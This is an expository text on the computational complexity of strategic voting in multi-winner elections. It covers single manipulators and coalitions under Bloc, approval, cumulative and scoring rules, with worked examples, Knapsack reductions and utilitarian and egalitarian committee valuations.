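Adding up utilities has limits too, because it cannot represent some preferences over committees. Obraztsova and colleagues mention a voter who wants at least one of a and b on the committee, and at least one of c and d. This voter prefers {a, c} to {c, d}, so a must have a higher utility than d. But the voter also prefers {b, d} to {a, b}, so d must have a higher utility than a, which is a contradiction. Obraztsova and colleagues knew of no work on manipulation with such preferences.

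Several simpler aims are special cases in which every utility is 0 or 1. To get candidate p onto the committee, the manipulator values p at 1 and everyone else at 0, and sets q = 1. To keep p off it, the manipulator values p at 0 and everyone else at 1, and sets q = k, since a committee that includes p is worth only k − 1. To elect every member of a set D, the manipulator values the members of D at 1 and the others at 0, and sets q to the size of D. Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2008) introduced some of these aims in *A Broader Picture of the Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections* to find out whether the general definition had made manipulation look harder than it is.

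### Bloc and approval voting

The 2007 paper states without proof that the manipulator's problem can be solved in polynomial time for SNTV, Bloc and approval voting. *Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections* (Meir, Procaccia and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm for ℓ-Bloc with any ℓ up to k, which covers SNTV and Bloc.

Suppose ten honest voters and one manipulator fill four seats under Bloc, so that each ballot approves four of the seven candidates.

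| Candidate | Honest approvals | Utility | Total after sincere ballot | Total after best ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| b | 7 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| c | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| d | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| e | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| f | 5 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| g | 1 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

A sincere manipulator approves f, g, d and a. Then a, b and d win seats, and c, e and f tie for the fourth. The tie-break gives that seat to c, the least valuable of the three, so the committee is worth 7 + 1 + 8 + 2 = 18.

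The algorithm starts from the fourth-highest honest score, which is 6. Candidates a and b are above it, and the manipulator can treat their seats as settled. No other candidate can reach a's score. Candidates who start on 6 could tie with b, but the tie-break would replace b only with someone worth even less to the manipulator.

The manipulator cannot get g elected, and approving f would not help either. One more approval would bring f to 6, which is at best enough to tie, and the tie-breaking order ranks f last.

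That leaves two seats for c, d and e, who all have 6. The manipulator approves the two most valuable, d and e, which puts them ahead of c. The ballot must contain two more approvals, which can safely go to a and b. The committee {a, b, d, e} is worth 21, so the answer is yes for any q up to 21 and no above that.

Approving c as well would not improve the committee. Candidates b, c, d and e would then each have 7 approvals and compete for three seats. The tie-break would leave out d rather than b, who is worth only 1, and the committee would be worth 15.

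In general, let A be the set of candidates above the k-th highest honest score and B the set of candidates tied at that score. The manipulator approves the k − |A| most valuable members of B and gives any remaining approvals to candidates in A. If ℓ is smaller than k − |A|, the manipulator approves the ℓ most valuable members of B, and the tie-break fills the other seats with the least valuable members. Under SNTV with the same scores, the manipulator gives the single approval to d, c gets the last seat, and the committee is worth 18.

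Although approval voting lets each voter approve any number of candidates, Meir and colleagues show that a manipulator always has an optimal ballot with exactly k approvals, where k is the committee size. Given any optimal ballot, the manipulator can withdraw approval from the losers and add it for the winners without changing the committee, which leaves a ballot that approves exactly the k winners. The Bloc algorithm finds such a ballot.

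The best approval ballot can be sincere, meaning that the manipulator prefers every approved candidate to every unapproved one. In the example, the manipulator could approve everyone worth at least 5, namely f, g, d, a and e, and get the same committee worth 21. According to *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), approval voting is immune to manipulation only when voters divide the candidates into two classes. A voter with finer preferences has several sincere ballots and must still work out which ballot is best.

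### Cumulative voting and the Knapsack problem

Under cumulative voting, each voter may divide a fixed number of points among the candidates in any way. Procaccia and colleagues proved that this freedom makes manipulation NP-complete even for one manipulator.

The proof reduces from Knapsack, a standard NP-complete problem. Given items with weights and values, and a bag that can carry a total weight of b, the problem is to decide whether some selection worth at least q fits in the bag. Suppose the bag can carry 10, and there are three items: A weighs 7 and is worth 10, B weighs 6 and is worth 8, and C weighs 4 and is worth 5. A leaves too little room for either of the others. B and C together weigh exactly 10 and are worth 13, the best possible value.

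The corresponding election has three seats, nine candidates and six honest voters, and every voter has 10 points to distribute. Each item becomes a candidate whose utility to the manipulator is the item's value. The other six candidates, three blockers and three fillers, have zero utility. Three honest voters each give all 10 points to a different blocker. The other three each give a different item candidate 11 points minus the item's weight, and the rest to a different filler.

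| Candidate | Honest points | Points needed to reach 11 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Three blockers | 10 each | 1 each | 0 |
| Three fillers | 6, 5 and 3 | 5, 6 and 8 | 0 |

Without the manipulator's ballot, the blockers hold all three seats. An item candidate who ties with them at 10 points loses, because the blockers have lower utility. The candidate therefore needs 11 points, and the number it lacks equals the item's weight. The manipulator's 10 points correspond to the bag's capacity. Giving 6 to B and 4 to C elects both of them along with one blocker, for a committee worth 13. No selection of items worth 14 fits in the bag, so the manipulator cannot elect a committee worth 14.

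The same construction works for any list of N items. It discards any item too heavy for the bag, then uses 2N honest voters, 3N candidates, N seats and b points per voter. An item of weight w becomes a candidate with b − w + 1 points from the honest voters. Since there are as many seats as items, only the b points on the ballot limit whom the manipulator can elect. Any good selection of items can be turned into a successful ballot, and vice versa, so a fast method for the manipulator's problem would also solve Knapsack quickly.

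Cumulative voting is easy to manipulate when there is a single seat, because the manipulator can test each candidate in turn by giving that candidate every point. The problem is also polynomial for any constant number of seats, because the manipulator can go through all the committees and add up the points each one needs. It becomes NP-hard only when the number of seats can grow, even though a single manipulator has no ballots to coordinate and no disagreement about the aim.

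The proof also depends on large numbers. Like Partition, Knapsack is easy when the weights are small, and Meir and colleagues note that the manipulation problem for cumulative voting can be solved in polynomial time if the number of points per voter is at most polynomial in the size of the election. Computational hardness therefore doesn't protect elections in which each voter has ten or a hundred points.

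Meir and colleagues found that adding seats also makes a problem harder for an election organiser who can add or remove voters under approval voting. Earlier work had shown that, with a single seat, making a candidate p win is NP-hard, but preventing p from winning can be done in polynomial time. With more seats, keeping p out is NP-hard too. This is because replacing every ballot with one that approves exactly the candidates the original left out reverses the order of the scores. The problem of getting p into the only seat then becomes the problem of keeping p off a committee of m − 1, where m is the number of candidates.

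### When every wanted candidate counts the same

With 0/1 utilities, manipulating cumulative voting again takes only polynomial time, whatever the number of points. A committee with q wanted members has room for only k − q others, so the manipulator must lift q wanted candidates above the (k − q + 1)-th strongest unwanted one. This takes the fewest points for the q wanted candidates with the highest scores from the honest voters. The algorithm adds up the points these candidates need and checks whether the manipulator has enough.

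Suppose the manipulator in the nine-candidate election values A, B and C at 1 each. To elect two of them, both must overtake the second-strongest blocker, who has 10 points. C needs 4 points and B needs 6, so the manipulator has just enough. Electing all three would take 17. Because the wanted candidates all have the same value, the manipulator can start with those who need the fewest points. In Knapsack, items can also differ in value, so a heavy item may be a better choice than a light one.

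Meir and colleagues remark that this algorithm also works for a coalition. Cumulative voting does not restrict how a voter spreads points, so r manipulators with 10 points each can do exactly what one manipulator with 10r points could, and the coalition can run the same algorithm on its pooled points. Pooling would not work under ℓ-Bloc, where a ballot can give each candidate at most one point.

The remark includes weighted voters. The argument holds for them if a voter of weight w gets w times as many points to distribute freely, but it can fail if the voter's ballot counts as w identical ballots and points are indivisible. For example, with one point per voter, the manipulators may have enough total weight but be unable to divide it as needed between the candidates they want, as under weighted veto.

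The coalition in this remark also has a single utility function, so the remark doesn't consider how to combine different utilities. The 2008 remark is a partial exception to the statement by Bredereck and colleagues, in their paper on coalitions, that they knew of no previous work on coalitional manipulation of multiwinner elections. It covers only one voting rule and coalitions whose members want the same candidates.

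### Borda and other scoring rules

Meir and colleagues solved the 0/1 case for scoring rules in general. They first showed how to test whether a manipulator can elect a given committee of k members. The manipulator ranks the members in the top k places, from lowest honest score to highest, and then ranks the other candidates below them in the same order. This ballot gives the most points to the members who need them most and the fewest to the strongest outsiders, so it elects the committee if any ballot can.

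With 0/1 utilities, the manipulator has to test only the committee made up of the q wanted candidates with the highest honest scores and the k − q highest scorers among the rest. One committee is enough because, if a ballot gets a weaker candidate elected instead of a stronger one, swapping the two on the ballot also swaps them on the committee. This argument does not help when utilities vary, because the weaker candidate may have higher utility. Meir and colleagues therefore left open which scoring rules, if any, are NP-hard to manipulate with general utilities.

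Obraztsova and colleagues studied this question under other tie-breaking rules. A lexicographic rule follows a fixed order of the candidates, while a random rule draws lots among those who are tied. Under the random rule, the manipulator maximises expected utility.

One of their polynomial algorithms covers ℓ-approval with any number of seats. It considers only three groups of candidates: the lowest scorers among those sure of a seat, those tied for the last seats, and the highest scorers among the losers. One extra approval cannot change whether anyone else wins. The algorithm tries every way of dividing the ℓ approvals among the three groups, always choosing the members of each group that the manipulator values most. Leftover approvals go to candidates whose result is already decided.

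This works for random ties, but under a lexicographic rule the most valuable member of a group is not always the best one to approve. Suppose x, y and z are tied for two seats and are worth 10, 9 and 0 to the manipulator, who has one approval to give, and the tie-breaking order is x, z, y. Approving x elects x and z, while approving y elects both y and x, because x wins the tie for the other seat. The problem is still solvable in polynomial time, but the manipulator needs a different algorithm, such as the one below for all scoring rules.

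Obraztsova and colleagues also proved that the problem is polynomial for every scoring rule if the number of seats is constant. With lexicographic tie-breaking, their algorithm tests every committee, which takes on the order of n·m^(k+2) steps for n voters, m candidates and k seats. For 100 voters, 50 candidates and ten seats, that is about 2.4 × 10²² steps. Random tie-breaking needs a more complicated method, because the manipulator has to choose both the certain winners and the group that will draw lots. Another algorithm handles 0/1 utilities when ties go in the manipulator's favour, complementing Meir and colleagues' result for ties that go against the manipulator.

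The case of general utilities and an unlimited number of seats remained open. Obraztsova and colleagues conjectured that it is NP-hard, and Bredereck and colleagues still cited the conjecture in 2019. When ties are broken lexicographically, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, and the proof is short.

If a manipulator can elect a committee of k candidates, they can do so with a ballot that ranks its members in the top k places. If a ballot that elects the committee ranks a winner below a loser, swapping the two cannot lower the winner's score or raise the loser's, so the same committee still wins.

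Suppose we know which winner finishes last and which of the top k places that candidate has on the ballot. This fixes the candidate's final score. For every other candidate and every place, we can then check whether the candidate would finish ahead of the last winner, using the tie order if their scores are equal. A candidate may take one of the top k places only if they would finish ahead from there, and a lower place only if they would finish behind. The manipulator then has to match candidates to permitted places so that the top k are worth as much as possible. This is the assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. The manipulator can repeat this for all m × k combinations of last winner and place.

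In a Borda election with four candidates and two seats, two honest voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d and a third ranks them d, c, b, a. This gives 6 points to a, 5 to b, 4 to c and 3 to d. Ties are broken alphabetically. The manipulator values a at 0, b at 3, c at 6 and d at 10. If the manipulator votes sincerely, all four candidates finish with 6 points, so a and b win, a committee the manipulator values at 3.

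Suppose instead that d is the last winner and is ranked first on the ballot, for a total of 6 points. Candidate a has at least 6 points wherever the manipulator ranks it and beats d in a tie, so a must go second. Candidate b would tie with d and win the tie-break if ranked third, so b must go last and c third. The ballot d, a, c, b elects a with 8 points and d with 6, for a committee worth 10, and no other combination does better. The manipulator ranks a second, even though a is the least valuable candidate, because a will win anyway and the points would otherwise go to d's rivals.

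Breaking ties in the manipulator's favor is also lexicographic, with candidates in descending order of utility, and breaking them against the manipulator uses ascending order. So no scoring rule with easily computed points is NP-hard for one manipulator unless P = NP, which answers Meir and colleagues' question. The proof does not cover random tie-breaking, so the conjecture could still be true there. Candidates who draw lots must all finish on exactly the same score, so the manipulator can't simply move them to the top of the ballot.

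The proof also does not carry over to coalitions. With one manipulator, a candidate's place on the ballot determines their final score, but with two, the score depends on the candidate's places on both ballots, so the coalition has to find two assignments whose points add up correctly. Under Borda, this is the Permutation Sum problem, which is NP-complete even when the election has only one seat.

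## What a coalition can want from a committee

A single manipulator can judge a committee by adding up the utilities they assign to its members. A coalition has several utility functions, and the manipulators may disagree about which committee is best even when they all have good reasons to work together. Bredereck and colleagues proposed a model for this in 2017 and expanded it in a 2021 journal article.

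They rejected two simpler ways of stating the coalition's aim. One is to name a single candidate who must win a seat, as in a single-winner election. By that standard, a hiring panel shortlisting ten applicants would succeed even if it got one good applicant and nine bad ones. The other is to name the whole committee the coalition wants. Obraztsova and colleagues call a manipulator who accepts only one exact committee "extremely inflexible", and a coalition may have no single committee in mind. If it likes 20 candidates equally and there are ten seats, 184,756 committees would suit it perfectly, whereas with one seat it would have only 20 candidates to test.

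In the model, each manipulator i has a utility function u_i that assigns a non-negative integer to every candidate. The coalition combines its members' utilities into one value for each committee. The problem is to decide whether the coalition's r ballots can produce a committee with a value of at least q. Some later work on approval-based rules uses sets of approved candidates instead of utility functions.

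### Three ways to value a committee

Bredereck and colleagues define three values for a committee S. The utilitarian value is the sum of all the manipulators' utilities:

util(S) = Σ_i Σ_{c∈S} u_i(c)

The egalitarian value is the utility of the manipulator who gets least from the committee:

egal(S) = min_i Σ_{c∈S} u_i(c)

The candidate-wise egalitarian value counts each candidate at the lowest utility any manipulator assigns, then adds these numbers up:

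candegal(S) = Σ_{c∈S} min_i u_i(c)

Bredereck and colleagues illustrate the definitions with the six pieces of music from the jury example and a coalition of two, here called the Beethoven fan and the Mozart fan.

| Piece | Beethoven fan | Mozart fan | Sum | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B5: Beethoven, Piano Concerto No. 5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| B6: Beethoven, Symphony No. 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
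| MC: Mozart, Clarinet Concerto | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| MJ: Mozart, "Jeunehomme" Concerto | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| FF: *Final Fantasy* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Pirates of the Caribbean* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The committee {B5, MC} gives the Beethoven fan 10 + 4 = 14 and the Mozart fan 1 + 5 = 6. Its utilitarian value is the sum of these totals, 20, and its egalitarian value is the smaller one, 6. Its candidate-wise egalitarian value is the sum of the lower value for each candidate, which is 1 + 4 = 5, with the 1 coming from the Mozart fan for B5 and the 4 from the Beethoven fan for MC.

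The same calculation for every pair of classical pieces gives these results:

| Committee | Beethoven fan | Mozart fan | util | egal | candegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B5, B6 | 15 | 3 | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| B5, MC | 14 | 6 | **20** | 6 | 5 |
| B5, MJ | 10 | 8 | 18 | **8** | 1 |
| B6, MC | 9 | 7 | 16 | 7 | **6** |
| B6, MJ | 5 | 9 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| MC, MJ | 4 | 12 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

A different committee is best under each evaluation. The egalitarian choice, {B5, MJ}, consists of each fan's favourite piece, and neither fan much likes the other's. Candidate-wise evaluation ranks this pair last, because a piece that pleases only one fan adds nothing to a committee's score.

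Bredereck and colleagues have a use in mind for this measure other than fairness. Suppose the candidates are investments and the manipulators are financial experts who all want high returns and disagree only about how much each investment will earn. Counting each investment at its most pessimistic forecast gives a "guaranteed" benefit for the whole selection.

The three values always satisfy candegal(S) ≤ egal(S) ≤ util(S)/r. No manipulator values a candidate below the minimum for that candidate, so every manipulator's total is at least candegal(S). The smallest total, egal(S), cannot exceed the average, util(S)/r. A coalition that reaches q under the candidate-wise evaluation therefore gives every member at least q. The converse is false, since {B5, MJ} gives both fans at least 8 but has a candidate-wise value of 1.

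### When the total rises and a member loses

A utilitarian coalition may leave one of its members worse off than sincere voting would. In another example from Bredereck and colleagues, the two fans vote in an SNTV election for two seats. Of the three honest voters, two vote for FF and one for MJ.

If the fans vote sincerely, the Beethoven fan votes for B5 and the Mozart fan for MJ. FF and MJ then win with two votes each. This committee gives the Beethoven fan a utility of 0 and the Mozart fan a utility of 7. If both fans vote for B5 instead, B5 and FF win with two votes each, and MJ has one. Their total utility rises from 7 to 11, but the Mozart fan's utility falls from 7 to 1.

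The Beethoven fan cannot bring this about alone, because B5 needs both votes. The Mozart fan would lose 6 by helping, and so has no reason to help without compensation. The Beethoven fan would gain 10, so if utility can be measured in money, any payment between 6 and 10 leaves both better off. With a payment of 8, the Beethoven fan ends up with 2 instead of 0, and the Mozart fan with 9 instead of 7. An equal split of the total of 11 would not persuade the Mozart fan, who would get 5.5 but could get 7 by voting sincerely.

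*Coalitional Voting Manipulation* (Bachrach, Elkind and Faliszewski, 2011) bases a model of single-winner manipulation on payments of this kind. Manipulators express their utilities in a common currency and can commit to paying one another. A coalition then benefits from electing a candidate exactly when its members' total utility is higher than under the sincere winner, because those who gain can compensate those who lose and still be better off.

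*Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) lets voters agree before the election on payments that are made only if a particular alternative wins. In one example, five voters will get a default alternative unless they all rank another one first. The other alternative is worth 17 to them in total and the default 13, but only one voter prefers it. That voter gains 8 from it and promises a total of 4 to the three voters who would lose, so all five can support it without anyone being worse off. Kavner proves that, under this consensus rule, some set of payments always makes an outcome with the highest total utility stable, meaning that no group can gain by breaking away. For other rules, Kavner gives only conditions that a profitable breakaway must meet.

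Both papers concern elections with one winner. A coalition that wants to elect a committee could use similar contracts, which need not list every possible committee. Since utilities add up across candidates, the members can agree on a separate payment for each candidate who wins a seat.

Utilitarian evaluation is harder to justify if the manipulators cannot pay one another, for example because the law forbids it or because they care about things that money cannot replace. Bredereck and colleagues introduced the egalitarian evaluations for such coalitions, but these can also leave a manipulator worse off than sincere voting would. In the SNTV election, FF wins a seat whatever the two fans do, so they can influence only the other seat. The best egalitarian choice for that seat is MC, which gives them 4 and 5. The Mozart fan would get 7 if both voted sincerely.

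The 2017 version of the paper has a more striking example, although it presents the case only as a problem for utilitarian coalitions. Strategic voting raises one manipulator's utility from 21 to 110 and lowers the other's from 119 to 108, so the total rises from 140 to 218. An egalitarian coalition would also approve, because the lower of the two utilities rises from 21 to 108.

A coalition that wants to rule out such losses can do so within the egalitarian model by changing the numbers. Let s_i be what manipulator i would get if everyone voted sincerely, and replace u_i(c) with u_i(c) − s_i/k for every candidate. A committee has k members, so its value to manipulator i falls by exactly s_i and now measures the gain over sincere voting. The egalitarian value is then the smallest gain, and it is at least zero exactly when nobody loses. (Multiplying all the numbers by k and adding a constant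 turns them back into whole numbers of zero or more.)

### One utility function or several

Under the utilitarian and candidate-wise egalitarian evaluations, the coalition can replace its members' utility functions with a single one. In the utilitarian case, the order of the two sums does not matter:

Σ_i Σ_{c∈S} u_i(c) = Σ_{c∈S} Σ_i u_i(c)

So under the utilitarian evaluation, the value of a committee is the sum of u′(c) over its members, where u′(c) is the sum of all the manipulators' utilities for candidate c. Under the candidate-wise evaluation, the value is by definition also a sum of u′(c) over the members, but u′(c) is the lowest utility any manipulator has for c. The last two columns of the table of pieces list the two versions of u′. The utilitarian coalition's best pair is the two pieces with the highest sums, 11 and 9, and the candidate-wise coalition's best pair is the two with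 the highest minimums, 4 and 2.

After this step, the coalition has the preferences of a single manipulator but still has r ballots to fill in, so algorithms for one manipulator do not automatically solve its problem.

An egalitarian coalition cannot merge its utility functions in this way. Suppose a single utility function ranked committees of two as the egalitarian evaluation does. {B5, MJ} has an egalitarian value of 8 and {B5, B6} has 3, so the function would have to give MJ a higher value than B6. But {MC, B6} has a value of 7 and {MC, MJ} has 4, so it would also have to give B6 a higher value than MJ, a contradiction. The usefulness of each piece depends on the rest of the committee, because the coalition needs something for the Mozart fan if B5 is the other member and something for the Beethoven fan if MC is.

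As a result, egalitarian coalitions can have aims that no single manipulator in this model can have. One, described earlier, is to elect at least one of a and b and at least one of c and d. No sum of utilities can represent this aim, but an egalitarian coalition of two can. One member values a and b at 1 and everyone else at 0, the other does the same for c and d, and they set q = 1. The egalitarian value then reaches 1 exactly when the committee includes someone from each pair.

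With a single seat, the two egalitarian evaluations are identical. If S contains only candidate c, there is nothing to add up, and both formulas give

egal({c}) = candegal({c}) = min_i u_i(c).

The coalition can then use this minimum as its single utility function. One candidate can make up for another's low value to some manipulator only when the coalition is choosing two or more winners. The SNTV example was in effect a single-seat election, because FF was certain to win and was worth nothing to either fan. The egalitarian coalition therefore had to settle for MC and could not combine B5 with MJ.

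### Ties and fixed orders

A coalition can't always avoid a tie for the last seats, so the model needs a tie-breaking rule. Candidates who belong to every tied committee are confirmed, those who belong to some but not all are pending, and the rest have lost. The pending candidates all have the same score and compete for the remaining seats.

Lexicographic tie-breaking fills these seats from a fixed order. Optimistic tie-breaking chooses the tied committee with the highest value under the coalition's own evaluation, and pessimistic tie-breaking chooses the one with the lowest. If several tied committees share that value, the rule may pick any of them.

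Suppose the Beethoven fan votes for B5 and the Mozart fan for MC in the SNTV election. FF has two votes and is confirmed, while B5, MC and MJ have one each and are pending for the other seat. For a utilitarian coalition, optimistic tie-breaking elects B5, for a total of 11, and pessimistic tie-breaking elects MJ, for a total of 7. For an egalitarian coalition, optimistic tie-breaking elects MC, with a value of 4, and pessimistic tie-breaking elects MJ, with a value of 0.

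Bredereck and colleagues show that for utilitarian and candidate-wise egalitarian coalitions, as for a single manipulator, optimistic and pessimistic tie-breaking are equivalent to breaking ties by a fixed order of the candidates. They compute u′ and sort the candidates by it, from highest to lowest for optimistic tie-breaking and from lowest to highest for pessimistic. The confirmed candidates contribute the same amount to every tied committee, so the committee with the highest total is the one that adds the pending candidates with the highest u′. Computing the order takes O(m(r + log m)) steps, and the coalition can do it before seeing any ballots. An algorithm that works for every fixed order therefore also works for optimistic and pessimistic tie-breaking.

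For an egalitarian coalition, no fixed order imitates optimistic tie-breaking in general. Suppose the four classical pieces are tied. If one seat is open, the best choice is MC, whose lower utility is 4, against 2 for B6, 1 for B5 and 0 for MJ, so the order must put MC first. But if two seats are open, the best pair is {B5, MJ}, so the order would have to put both of these before MC.

Pessimistic tie-breaking has the same problem. The worst single piece, MJ, has a value of 0, but it is not in the worst pair, {B5, B6}, which has a value of 3.

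Bredereck and colleagues prove that the right tie-breaking order can depend on the utilities, the committee size, the confirmed candidates and the pending candidates all at once. Their proof uses three cases with a two-seat committee. If all four classical pieces are tied and no candidate is confirmed, optimistic tie-breaking elects B5 and MJ. If FF is already confirmed, only one seat is open and MC gets it. If B5 drops out of the tie and nobody is confirmed, the best remaining pair is {B6, MC}, so MJ, which won a seat in the first case, is now the only one of the three left out.

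When all four are known, some order always gives the right result, since the coalition can list the members of the best committee first. But it has to find that committee, and this alone is NP-hard for an optimistic egalitarian coalition.

### What the model assumes

The coalition knows every honest ballot exactly, and the honest voters do not react to what it does. A fast algorithm that relies on this may be less useful to a coalition that has only opinion polls.

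Utilities are also additive. Meir and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly for one manipulator and did not consider more elaborate utility functions. Under this assumption, no coalition member can object to a committee because two of its winners work badly together, or value a pair of winners at more than the sum of their separate utilities. An egalitarian coalition's group preferences can be non-additive, but only because its members have different additive preferences.

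The evaluations also require the manipulators' numbers to be comparable with one another. If the Mozart fan used a scale three times as large, giving the four classical pieces 3, 6, 15 and 21, the sums would become 13, 11, 19 and 21. The best utilitarian pair would change from {B5, MC} to {MC, MJ}, although nobody's preferences had changed. Money provides a common scale for a coalition that makes payments, but other coalitions have to agree on one.

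The same example shows why a manipulator might lie to the rest of the coalition. If the two fans can elect any pair, the Mozart fan can triple the reported utilities and get both Mozart pieces, truly worth 12 to that fan, instead of a committee worth 6. In an egalitarian coalition, the Mozart fan can gain by understating utilities. If the fan claims to value each Mozart piece at 2 and each Beethoven piece at 0, {MC, MJ} gives each fan a reported total of 4, while every other pair gives the Mozart fan a reported total of at most 2. The coalition therefore chooses the two Mozart pieces, and the fan gets a true utility of 12 instead of the 8 that honest reporting would have given. The model treats the utilities as known, so it leaves out this kind of lying.

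Finally, the members have to cast the ballots that the coalition assigns them. In the SNTV election, the Mozart fan could agree to vote for B5 and then vote for MJ instead, so the plan needs a binding agreement or a payment that depends on the result. With a contract like Kavner's, nobody needs to see anyone's ballot, because the payment is due only if B5 wins.

The model also takes the list of manipulators as given. Bachrach and colleagues criticise this approach in work on single-winner elections because it does not explain how a coalition forms or chooses which candidate to support. They point out that a larger coalition is not always better off. If a new member dislikes the coalition's candidate and has too little influence to change the result, the others would have to compensate that voter for no benefit, so they may prefer to leave the voter out.

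## Maximising the coalition's total utility

Under ℓ-Bloc, a coalition that cares only about its members' total utility can find its best ballots in polynomial time, however many seats there are. The same algorithm works for candidate-wise egalitarian evaluation, because in both cases the coalition can combine its members' utilities for each candidate c into a single value u′(c). Optimistic and pessimistic tie-breaking are then each equivalent to breaking ties by a fixed order of the candidates, so Bredereck and colleagues need an algorithm only for fixed orders.

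The coalition's r ballots contain rℓ approvals, which it can treat as a common pool. As with a single seat, if no candidate gets more than r approvals, the coalition can always assign them to the ballots in rotation. It therefore only has to decide how many approvals each candidate should get.

Suppose 12 honest voters and two manipulators fill three seats, and each ballot approves two of six candidates (k = 3, ℓ = 2, r = 2). Ties are broken in the coalition's favour.

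| Candidate | Honest approvals | Utility to first manipulator | Utility to second manipulator | Total, u′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| d | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| e | 3 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| f | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

If both manipulators vote sincerely, the first approves e and c, and the second approves f and d. Candidates a, b, c and d then have five approvals each, and the tie-break elects a, c and d, which gives the coalition a total utility of 13.

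The coalition would most like to elect c, e and f, who are worth 23 together. Each needs five approvals to tie with a and b, so the coalition would have to add 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 approvals, but it has only four. If it works down the list by value, it gives two approvals to e and two to f, and a takes the third seat, for a total of 19. If it instead gives two approvals to e and one each to c and d, it elects those three, for a total of 20. Choosing candidates in order of value fails because some of them use up approvals that would add more to the total if given to others.

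### Fixing the last winner

Approving one candidate can raise the score that all the others have to beat, so it is hard to say how many approvals each candidate needs. The algorithm avoids this problem by guessing the lowest score z of any winner and the winner x who comes last in the tie-breaking order among winners with that score. It tries every combination of z and x and keeps the best committee it finds. The polynomial algorithm for a single manipulator with a fixed tie-breaking order also starts by guessing the last winner.

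Once z and x are fixed, any other candidate must finish ahead of x to win, either with more than z approvals or with exactly z and an earlier place in the tie-breaking order. The algorithm then takes these steps, where s(c) is the number of honest approvals for c.

1. Give x the z − s(x) approvals it needs to reach z. If this number is negative or greater than r, the guess is impossible.
2. Find the candidates who are already ahead of x on honest approvals alone. They are certain to win. If there are k or more of them, x cannot win, so the guess is impossible.
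3. For every other candidate c, compute the number of approvals c needs to finish ahead of x. This is z − s(c) if c comes before x in the tie-breaking order and z + 1 − s(c) if c comes after. Anyone who needs more than r is out of reach.
4. Fill the remaining seats with the most valuable set of candidates whose needs add up to no more than the approvals left.

Step 4 is a knapsack problem. Each candidate within reach is an item, with its need as the weight and u′ as the value, and the remaining approvals are the capacity. Unlike in ordinary Knapsack, the number of items chosen is fixed, because the committee must have exactly k members.

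In the example, the tie-breaking order is e, f, c, d, a, b. Suppose the algorithm guesses that z = 5 and that d is the last winner. Candidate d needs one approval, which leaves three. No candidate is certain to win, since a and b have five approvals but lose ties to d. To finish ahead of d, candidates e and f need two approvals each, and a, b and c need one each. The algorithm has to choose two of these five that together need at most three approvals. The best choice is c and e, which gives the committee {c, d, e}, worth 20.

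The results for every possible last winner with z = 5 are as follows.

| Last winner | Approvals it needs | Approvals left | Best other winners | Committee's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 4 | e, f | 19 |
| b | 0 | 4 | a, e | 12 |
| c | 1 | 3 | a, e | 17 |
| d | 1 | 3 | c, e | **20** |
| e | 2 | 2 | a, b | 12 |
| f | 2 | 2 | a, b | 11 |

With z = 4, both a and b are certain to win, and the best committee is worth 12. With z = 6, the best committee is {a, b, c}, worth 9. No other value of z is possible, so 20 is the best the coalition can do.

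The ballots {c, e} and {d, e} achieve this. The first manipulator votes sincerely and the second approves e instead of f. The first manipulator's utility rises from 6 to 12 and the second's from 7 to 8, although the algorithm does not guarantee that every member gains.

For candidate-wise egalitarian evaluation, the coalition replaces the last column of the first table with the lower of each candidate's two utilities, which gives 1, 0, 2, 1, 2 and 2. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. The best achievable value is 5, because only {c, e, f} is worth 6 and the coalition is still one approval short of electing it.

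### Solving the knapsack

A computer can solve this knapsack by filling in a table. The entry in row i and column w is the highest value of any i candidates whose needs add up to exactly w. The algorithm considers the candidates one at a time. When it comes to a candidate with need d and value u, it compares each entry with the alternative of adding this candidate to a smaller set:

best(i, w) = max{ best(i, w), best(i − 1, w − d) + u }

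The algorithm updates the larger sets first, so it never counts a candidate twice. At the end, it takes the highest value in the row for the number of open seats, looking only at columns that the coalition's votes can cover.

Each candidate needs at most r approvals, so any set of fewer than k candidates needs at most kr in total. The table therefore has about k rows and kr columns. The algorithm updates it at most m times, so it takes on the order of k²mr steps. With 50 candidates, ten seats and ten manipulators, that is about 50,000 steps.

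### Getting rid of spare approvals

An ℓ-Bloc ballot must contain exactly ℓ approvals, so the coalition has to use its spare approvals without electing anyone it does not want. This is easy if the candidates chosen in step 4 can take all of them. Each of these candidates can receive up to r approvals, and extra approvals cannot make a winner lose.

If the coalition still has approvals left after giving r to each chosen candidate, it has enough for any set of candidates in step 4, and the problem is where to put the rest. Candidates who are sure to win can take r approvals each, as can those who would lose even with r approvals. A candidate who could win with the coalition's approvals but is supposed to lose can take at most one fewer than it needs to win.

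Too many approvals can therefore force the coalition to elect someone it does not particularly want. Suppose two manipulators and three honest voters fill two seats, and each ballot approves three of four candidates (k = 2, ℓ = 3, r = 2). The honest voters all approve a, and each leaves out a different one of b, c and d. Ties go against the coalition.

| Candidate | Honest approvals | Value to the coalition |
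|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 3 |
| d | 2 | 10 |

The coalition wants d to win. Both manipulators must approve d, who then has four approvals and loses every tie. They must still place four approvals among a, b and c. If they choose c as the other winner, c can receive two of these approvals and b can receive one, but a cannot receive any without finishing ahead of d, so they cannot place the fourth. If they choose a instead, a receives two approvals and b and c receive one each. The committee {a, d} is worth 11 to the coalition, which elects it when one manipulator leaves out b and the other leaves out c.

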